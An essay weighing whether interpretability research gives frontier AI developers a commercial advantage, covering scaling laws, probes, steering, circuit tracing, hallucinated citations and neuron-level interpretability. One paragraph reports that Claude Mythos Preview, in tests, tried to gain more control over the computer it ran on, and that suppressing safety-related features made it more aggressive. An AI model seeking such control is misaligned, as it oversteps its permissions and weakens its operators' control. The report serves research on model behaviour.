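# Whether understanding model internals gives frontier AI developers a competitive edge

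## The claim, and what "understanding" and "competitive edge" mean

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the best current capability, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules a finished model uses to answer a question. Those rules are encoded in billions of numbers set during training, which the engineers cannot read the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability is the research that studies these numbers to learn what a model represents and how it computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the steps of the computation.

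People study model internals out of scientific curiosity, or because they hope to catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. A developer that understands its models might also build better or cheaper products than one that does not. There is some reason to doubt this commercial case, since frontier models have improved for years through more computation, more data and better training while their makers could not say how they work inside.

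### Amodei's two remarks

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. He added that Anthropic would look for commercial uses of its own research that could give it a "unique advantage", especially in industries where explanations of decisions are "at a premium" (the essay mentions mortgage assessments). Competitors who did not want this to happen, he wrote, "too should invest more in interpretability!"

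In this sentence, Amodei announces an attempt and reports no results. He also meant it to provoke rivals into investing in interpretability. He wanted the science to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and a race in which every company invested would serve that purpose even if none got ahead. If his rivals had fully followed his advice, no company would have a unique advantage.

Earlier in 2025, Amodei had put the matter differently in a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The Council's president, Michael Froman, asked how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of a mission was marketing. Amodei offered interpretability as evidence of the company's sincerity. He said it had "no commercial value" for roughly the first four years that Anthropic worked on it,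 and that any value was only starting to appear in the distance. He added that the company had kept a team on it anyway, as a public good, and had published the work so that others could benefit.

The two remarks do not contradict each other, since research can have no commercial value for four years and gain it in the fifth. But each suited its audience. When the question was about marketing, the lack of commercial value made the work more credible, and when he was addressing rivals, the prospect of commercial value gave them a reason to pursue it. Together the remarks show that in early 2025 Anthropic's own chief executive thought the commercial value was still to come. Going further requires some technical background on what he could have meant by understanding a model.

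### How a language model comes about

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the layers between them process each position separately. Training sets the numbers that control these calculations, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers calculated along the way are called activations, and they depend on the input. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

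Pretraining is the long, main training run. The weights start out random. The procedure then feeds in enormous quantities of text, and at each token it nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". The resulting model is good at continuing text, whether or not the continuation is true. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completed a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays with "Pickleball", although there is no well-known person of that name. Asked the same question as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

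The difference comes from post-training, the further training that shapes a model into a usable product. Some of it trains the model on examples of good answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely.

Scaling means adding computation, data and parameters (another word for weights). Amodei described the finding behind it to the Council: with more computation and more data, and relatively simple algorithms, models get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. Researchers usually write such a scaling law as a power law,

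L ≈ A · C^(−b)

where L is the model's average prediction error above some floor, C is the computation spent on training, and A and b are positive constants that they fit to smaller runs. Each doubling of C then multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), which lets a developer estimate what a much larger run will achieve before paying for it. No term in the formula refers to anything inside the model.

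A model's internals are hard to read because most neurons, the basic units of a layer, respond to many unrelated things. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, patterns that each stand for a concept a person can name, with only a few active at once. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. A retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten criticizes this work because different teams got different features out of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

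### Degrees of understanding, with one fault as the test

"Understanding" covers several achievements, which are easiest to tell apart by following one fault, invented citations, through all of them. Asked for a source, chatbots often supply a plausible title, authors and journal for a paper that does not exist, and some of these references have been published. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that 18 of the 30 references in one published article on urinary surgery were fabricated.

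**Predicting from outside.** Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to restore it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models and was 35.3% among the five released in 2026. In a separate test of 13 models, *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14.23% and 94.93% of citations were invalid.

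Whenever Topaz and colleagues tested models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest gave the fewest real references. When a model named a real paper but got its authors wrong, it typically kept the true first author and made up the rest. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises a study by Linardon and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's GPT-4o fabricated 28 to 29% of citations on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% on major depression.

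A developer can warn users who ask about obscure topics, send their questions to a larger model, or check every reference against a database, all without examining the model's internals. These are behavioural methods, meaning testing, filtering and training that use only inputs and outputs. They give assurance only for conditions similar to those tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that two models may produce identical outputs through very different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

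**Reading a property from activations.** The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one for invented names, dates and citations. They had several openly available models write long factual answers, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each name, date and reference by web search and label it as supported or not. On these labels they trained the probe:

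p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, taken from a layer about 95% of the way up the model. The probe learns w, a list of the same length, and the number b. The function σ converts the sum to p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the token belongs to something invented. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, where 1 means that it always ranks an invented item above a real one and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, a method that involves asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning, scored 0.71 and takes more computation.

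In this comparison, reading the activations beat watching the outputs, but not by enough to make a detector ready to ship. Even a stronger detector, which also adds some trainable weights to the model, catches only about 70% of invented items if the user tolerates false alarms on 10% of real ones. When the team used the detector to make a model abstain, a meaningful drop in errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels are unreliable too. In a test with planted errors, the automatic checker found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of sound items. There is also no single "invented citation" signal. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), probes for one bibliographic field performed close to chance on the others.

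Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where v represents a concept and α sets how strongly to push. Anthropic did something similar with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that version of Claude brought up the bridge whatever the topic. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports that amplifying certain neurons produced more citation errors, and that suppressing them removed some of the errors without any outside search. These results are evidence that the activations affect the behaviour. A probe alone shows only that the activations contain certain information, which the model might not use.

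Steering can work without the developer understanding why, and then it can backfire. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active while the model was taking overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain more control over the computer it ran on. When Anthropic suppressed the features, the model became more aggressive. The blog attributes this to the features being part of the reasoning that held the model back.

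A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of a computation. In the standard example, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. The model might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital of Texas.

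To find out, they built a replacement model, a copy of Haiku in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. For this one sentence, they then computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others. They removed the minor features and grouped the rest by hand. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate the features that make the model write Austin. It also shows a more direct route that skips Texas.

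A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave an answer that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a parallel sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered Sacramento. This would be hard to explain if the state played no part in the answer.

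Other researchers have found the same structure elsewhere. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces it neuron by neuron in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, across 50 such questions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on an invented citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it said that it could not confidently name one. The team found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar names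 and topics suppress this group. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of these familiarity features, although the model had no paper of his to offer. This weakened the refusal, and the model gave a plausible title instead. When the team suppressed the familiarity features hard enough, the model eventually refused. When they activated those features in the Batson question, it made up a paper.

This diagnosis is far more specific than a fabrication rate. It locates the fault at the point where the model treats recognising a name as knowing the answer, which suggests what a repair should target. But Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also needed surprisingly strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features in a question about Michael Jordan did not produce a refusal, so they think they have found only part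 of the mechanism. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the analysis takes a few hours of human work per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. The 97 out of 100 result suggests that machines can take over some of this work, on a type of question whose answer researchers already knew.

**A theory of how training shapes the model** aims to explain why a fault such as hallucination arises. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, ordinary statistical pressure in pretraining leads it to produce false ones, and that the fault survives because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance p of being right has a higher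 expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, the expected score for guessing is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 3, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. The paper therefore proposes changing how existing benchmarks score uncertainty.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) contains a related theory about frequency. The relative frequencies of items, and of pairings between items and tasks, in the pretraining text act as a prior. When a prompt calls for a rare pairing, a more common one can override it. This fits Linardon's result on obscure disorders, and loosely fits Karpathy and the famous paper.

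The theories explain why models trained this way invent things but not what went wrong in one particular answer, while the circuit explains the particular answer but not the general tendency. We also can't infer from a good result which kind of understanding produced it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the Topaz study. It declined 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. Anthropic might have achieved this by tracing circuits or by rewarding "I don't know" in post-training, and outside measurements cannot distinguish the two.

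### Which of these count as understanding the internals

Barez and colleagues would call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims that an intervention can test. A probe that works for unknown reasons fails this standard, and Astral Codex Ten agrees that probes teach us very little about how AIs work. The same goes for newer tools in which a second model translates activations into plain English, since the translator is itself a black box.

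Requiring a developer to be able to draw the circuit is too strict for a commercial question. A customer who gets fewer invented references does not care whether the developer can do that, and a developer that made the improvement by reading activations did use the model's internals. So a probe counts as understanding here, though it provides a limited kind of knowledge. But when Obeso and colleagues ran detectors from one model over text that other models had written, the scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They conclude that the detectors mostly pick up general signs of factuality. If so, a company could screen a rival's output for fabrications using activations from its own model, and privileged access to the model that wrote the text would be less of an advantage than it seems.

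A scaling law, by contrast, predicts extremely well but describes nothing inside the model. Amodei allows for such knowledge in a footnote that lists economies and snowflakes among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. It would be odd to deny that this is understanding. But if it counted as understanding of internals, the claim would be true by definition, since no frontier developer plans a large run without a scaling law. Scaling laws therefore belong with the behavioural methods, as does, perhaps less comfortably, the argument of Kalai and colleagues about test scores. A theory of training counts as understanding of internals when it describes what forms inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, hypothesise that refusals arise because pretraining creates many separate features for particular kinds of harm, which post-training then links into a general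 feature for harmful requests.

A case counts under this working rule only if someone learns a property of the weights or activations, directly or through a tool, and does something different because of it. Access alone does not qualify, since ordinary training adjusts every weight in the model without teaching the engineers anything about them.

### What counts as a competitive edge

A competitive edge is a gain in price, cost, quality or market access that rivals do not have at the same time.

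A cost saving gives a developer an edge only while its competitors still pay the old cost. Obeso and colleagues note that checking one sentence against outside sources can take dozens of searches, so a probe that runs alongside the model at almost no cost could save real money. But if every developer runs one, prices fall and customers keep the saving. The size of the saving also matters. Amodei told the Council that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence falls roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer that cuts its costs by 20% is about two months ahead of the trend, and one that halves them is six months ahead.

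A temporary lead is still a competitive edge, and it can be worthwhile if the developer recovers what it spent or signs up customers who later find it hard to leave.

A developer with a distinct product sells something its competitors do not, such as a chatbot whose references a law firm can trust, and can charge more for it. Amodei's phrase "at a premium" seems to refer to this kind of edge.

An entry requirement is something that every competitor must have. If a regulator demanded an explanation for each automated decision, every supplier would have to provide one to stay in the market, so providing one would not set any supplier apart. Such a rule can still favour whoever meets it first, until the others catch up. A competitive edge does not have to be a "unique advantage", since an advantage that two or three developers share over the rest would still be worth having.

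### The four premises

Amodei's claim holds if four things are true of the same use of interpretability. It would not be enough to have a monitoring tool that works but that nobody pays for, and an explanation that customers want but that does not work. Even if each of the four is likely, all of them together may not be. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

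1. Knowledge of internals improves or cheapens a product. This is false if developers that use it ship nothing more accurate, more reliable or cheaper than they would have shipped anyway. A gain in the laboratory that disappears in use counts against it, as with a detector that throws away half the correct answers.

2. It does so better than methods that look only at behaviour. This is false if testing, filtering or output-based training achieves as much for the same money, including the computation that the interpretability budget could have bought. For citations the obvious competitor is a database lookup. Topaz and colleagues expect that to help, while in *GhostCite* online search had no consistent effect, so the contest is open.

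3. Someone pays for the difference, through a higher price, more sales or admission to a market that would otherwise be closed. This is false if buyers choose on capability and price and treat an account of the model's workings as a pleasant extra, or if a simpler kind of model already gives them the explanation they need.

4. Rivals cannot soon match it, where "soon" means before the developer has earned back what it spent. This is false if competitors can rebuild the methods from published papers, hire the people who know them, or reach the same result by another route.

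## The case that scaling and training did not need understanding

A sceptic may value interpretability as science but doubt that it gives a developer any commercial advantage. On this view, the large gains in AI came from computation, data and training methods. Developers chose those methods because they did well in tests, without knowing how they worked inside the model. A company can therefore lead without that knowledge, and any money it spends on interpretability is unavailable for scaling.

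Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research in his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those programs. Sutton added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

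The history supports the sceptic less than Sutton's remark about complexity does. He warned against building human knowledge into a system, whereas interpretability studies what a general method has learned by itself. A developer can follow his advice completely, train the largest model it can afford, and then study its internals. But if those internals are irredeemably complex, the developer may not find much it can use.

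### Where the gains came from

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the end of 2025, it found that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. It linked the speed-up to heavier use of reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

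Bigger training runs are only part of the explanation. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, because OpenAI was by then getting more out of post-training. This does not weaken the sceptic's case, since post-training of this kind relies on scored outputs and does not require looking inside the model.

It is hard to separate the contributions of computation and algorithms to AI progress. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this factor by removing well-known innovations from small models and measuring how much each one mattered. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others that they knew only from the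 literature accounted for less than another factor of 10.

Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design with attention layers that today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its scaling law has a larger exponent b, so its error falls faster as computation grows. If, to use invented numbers, b were 0.08 for the LSTM and 0.1 for the transformer, an LSTM would need computation proportional to C^1.25 to match a transformer trained with computation C. Every 10,000-fold increase in C would then make the transformer's advantage ten times larger. Counting this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930. The biggest algorithmic gain of the period was so large because developers were also buying more computation.

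The transformer's inventors at Google did not arrive at it by studying the insides of earlier networks. They tested it on translation and reported that it translated better and trained faster. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later tried several designs for the layers that process each position separately. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), he reported that some worked better, offered no explanation, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many current models use one of these designs. Some other changes did begin with a discovery about internals, but on this argument none was as important as the transformer.

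According to *AI #197*, a December 2026 issue of the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity also measures outputs. It is average prediction error on another scale, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

The evidence supports the sceptic on where the gains came from and how developers chose their methods. The point about money is much weaker. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after its early successes. In February 2026 investors valued Goodfire, an interpretability startup, at $1.25 billion. That is a thousandth of the $1.25 trillion valuation that thezvi reported for OpenAI that autumn in *AI #193*.

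Under the scaling law, a developer would lose little by moving some training computation to interpretability. If b is 0.1, moving 1% raises the error by about 0.1%. The industry's training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, which makes up that 1% in under three days. A stronger objection is that interpretability takes researchers away from training, since someone who can trace circuits could probably have improved the training instead.

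### Does the developer best known for interpretability lead?

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it is the developer that invests most visibly in interpretability. In its September 2025 funding announcement, it said its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion in August. OpenAI had reported reaching $10 billion in June, but Anthropic has since caught up.

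Anthropic's sales came mostly from programming help. The company said that Claude Code, its tool for software developers, was bringing in over $500 million a year only months after its full release. Anthropic built the models it had when this growth began in years when, by Amodei's account, interpretability had no commercial value.

It is also unclear who leads on capability. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, called OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it suggests that the top models are close and that the best one depends on the task.

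Several things other than interpretability could explain Anthropic's position. It concentrated early on programmers and business customers, and its stated mission may attract good researchers. AI may also be speeding up Anthropic's research. The company warned in the filing for its stock market listing, as quoted in thezvi, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic's success may also have paid for its interpretability team, rather than resulting from the team's work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers too, so there is no clean comparison group. With so few companies and so many differences between them, the comparison cannot show whether interpretability helped Anthropic.

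OpenAI, at least, seems to see some value in understanding model internals. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, it held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata.

### Whether full understanding is out of reach

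Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further than the sceptic about history. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that trying to reverse-engineer models is a mistake. A large model takes up about a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a human to grasp without losing what makes it work. They compare neural networks to complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. They also list interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed.

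Others in the field share some of this doubt. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although researchers might get some interesting clues. Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for research that it can test on practical tasks. Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, attempts to use maps of features for jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

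But Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour using knowledge of internals. They prefer a top-down approach, which looks for broad patterns of activation that correspond to properties such as honesty and then adjusts them. They criticise the most ambitious form of the research, which a company does not need in order to improve a product.

### Cammarata's reply

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the apparent tangle of concepts in single neurons was mostly never there. He had helped persuade the field that the tangle was real. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that used AI to explain neurons, and only about 1.7% of them were interpretable by its most generous measure. He also co-wrote an influential 2020 paper that attributed the tangle to superposition.

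Cammarata now thinks that most of the apparent jumble has a different cause, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The field's best-known example of a jumbled neuron, in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked at the images again, he saw that they all contained a V shape. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired on "pr", on some Bengali, and on strings of apparently random characters from web addresses, which turned out to be encoded words beginning with "pr".

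The main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He adds in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the auditors count and on what they regard as "one thing". He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

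The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and methods, so they are not directly comparable. A closer comparison exists for GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether a looser definition of "one main meaning" explains part of the increase.

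Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. A clever enough observer, human or AI, can find a theme in almost any collection of examples. Some people at OpenAI were far more enthusiastic, and one thought the essay might mark a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, considered it an important update on how these networks form but saw no sign that anyone would soon solve interpretability.

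One way to answer the charge of looseness is to check whether a neuron's description predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

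These are better tests than finding a theme by eye. But telling Colorado passages from random text is fairly easy, and the simulation covers only strong activations. The team also concedes that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

The team justifies its focus on strong activations with another experiment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They call this increase modest, and it may be for explaining the model, but a frontier developer might disagree. If b in the scaling law is 0.1, a model with 2.9% more error is equivalent to one trained with at least a quarter less computation. The activations that these descriptions leave out may therefore be worth a great deal of money.

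Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. Better descriptions of single neurons would not remove this worry. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in a group are needed to produce the group's effect on a model's answer. He started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz used three much smaller models and similar questions, such as who killed the father of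 the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is.

This made the models begin their answer with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases, and random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model and eight in another. The whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

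In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found a group of 12 neurons that passed the usual check against random neurons but seemed to carry nothing specific to the question. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but copying in their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The study is small and the groups are his own, so it doesn't refute Cammarata. It does show that a developer who has found neurons that change an answer may not have found the mechanism, and that a repair aimed at those neurons could miss other neurons that do the same thing.

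The essay has some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

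In Cammarata's account of InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn, and the interpretability was a side effect. In this case better engineering made understanding possible, which is the reverse of what Amodei hoped to sell.

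### What theory added to the steam engine

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares the situation to the steam engine. People knew that steam engines worked long before they knew why, and the effort to find out gave rise to thermodynamics. Ball thinks Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what that implies. The comparison is still relevant to the commercial question, because theory eventually changed what engineers could build.

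Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and by then James Watt had made his fortune. Engineers in Cornish mines had also learned by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal. Carnot showed that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form,

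η = 1 − T_c/T_h

where η is the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work, and T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, counted from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. Steam at 200°C raises it to about 36%. The formula told engineers what they could never achieve and which changes were worth pursuing. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out from Carnot's theory to design a new kind of engine, and his working version turned about a quarter of the fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the day.

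Goodfire claims on its website that every engineering discipline "has been gated by fundamental science" and that AI has now reached that point. The history of steam power contradicts this, since steam was a large industry for a century before the science arrived. The sceptic is right that an industry can get very far without theory, but Diesel's engine shows why theory can still be useful.

The comparison also favours theories of bulk behaviour. Thermodynamics relates quantities such as heat and temperature without following individual molecules. Its closest counterpart in AI is the scaling law, which developers already have. A catalogue of neurons is more like a description of every molecule in the boiler, and physicists needed a further theory, statistical mechanics, to connect the molecules to the temperature. Nobody has yet connected neurons to the behaviour of a whole model in this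 way, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably expect useful results to come first from theories of the whole model.

### "Not needed so far" and "would not help"

The record establishes that scaling and training did not need an understanding of model internals. It does not show whether understanding would have helped, because for most of that time nobody had much of it. If Cammarata's project could explain 1.7% of neurons in 2023, the success of that year's models is poor evidence of what a developer could have done with a model whose internals it understood.

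The two claims also differ in what they imply for competition. When all the leading developers scale, scaling sets them apart only to the extent that some can buy more computation than others. A rival with the same computation has to find its advantage elsewhere, perhaps in a training trick, a better product, or knowledge of model internals. Goodfire complains in *intentional design* that developers have no way to steer a model while it trains. If so, there may be room for improvement that tests on finished models do not reveal.

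To show that understanding would not help, the sceptic needs cases where developers understood a model's internals, used that knowledge and gained nothing over methods that take less effort. Some results point that way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what they respond to and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. A developer that already has labelled examples would gain little from switching to neurons as detectors, though a developer without any would get a usable detector without having to collect them.

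## Discoveries about internals that changed how models are built

Several changes to language models did begin with something that researchers saw inside an existing one. The best-documented cases concern attention layers. Each contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token it is processing, a head gives that token and each earlier one a relevance score x. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

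w_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N))

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head collects information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

### Induction heads and the H3 layer

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one head copies into each token information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for a token with that information, finds "sat", and makes "sat" more probable as the next word. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

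The Anthropic team proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better the more text it has read. In small models, in-context learning fell sharply when they switched the heads off. For large models, their main evidence was that the heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves.

Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to diagnose the weaknesses of state space models, a rival to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size summary at each token, so the computation grows almost in proportion to length. But these models predicted language less well, and it was unclear whether attention was inherently better or developers had spent more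 effort on it.

Fu and colleagues tested small models on two puzzles. The first requires recalling the token that followed a special marker, as an induction head does. The second, associative recall, requires finding the value that belongs to a key, so the answer after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. Attention scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker puzzle (chance is 5%), and 86% and 78% on associative recall (chance is 25%).

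The team concluded that these models could not reliably store a token after a particular event or compare tokens that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component keeps a short record of recent tokens. A multiplication then passes the value to a second component only if the previous token was the key, and the second component holds the value for the rest of the text. Another multiplication releases the value when the key appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8%.

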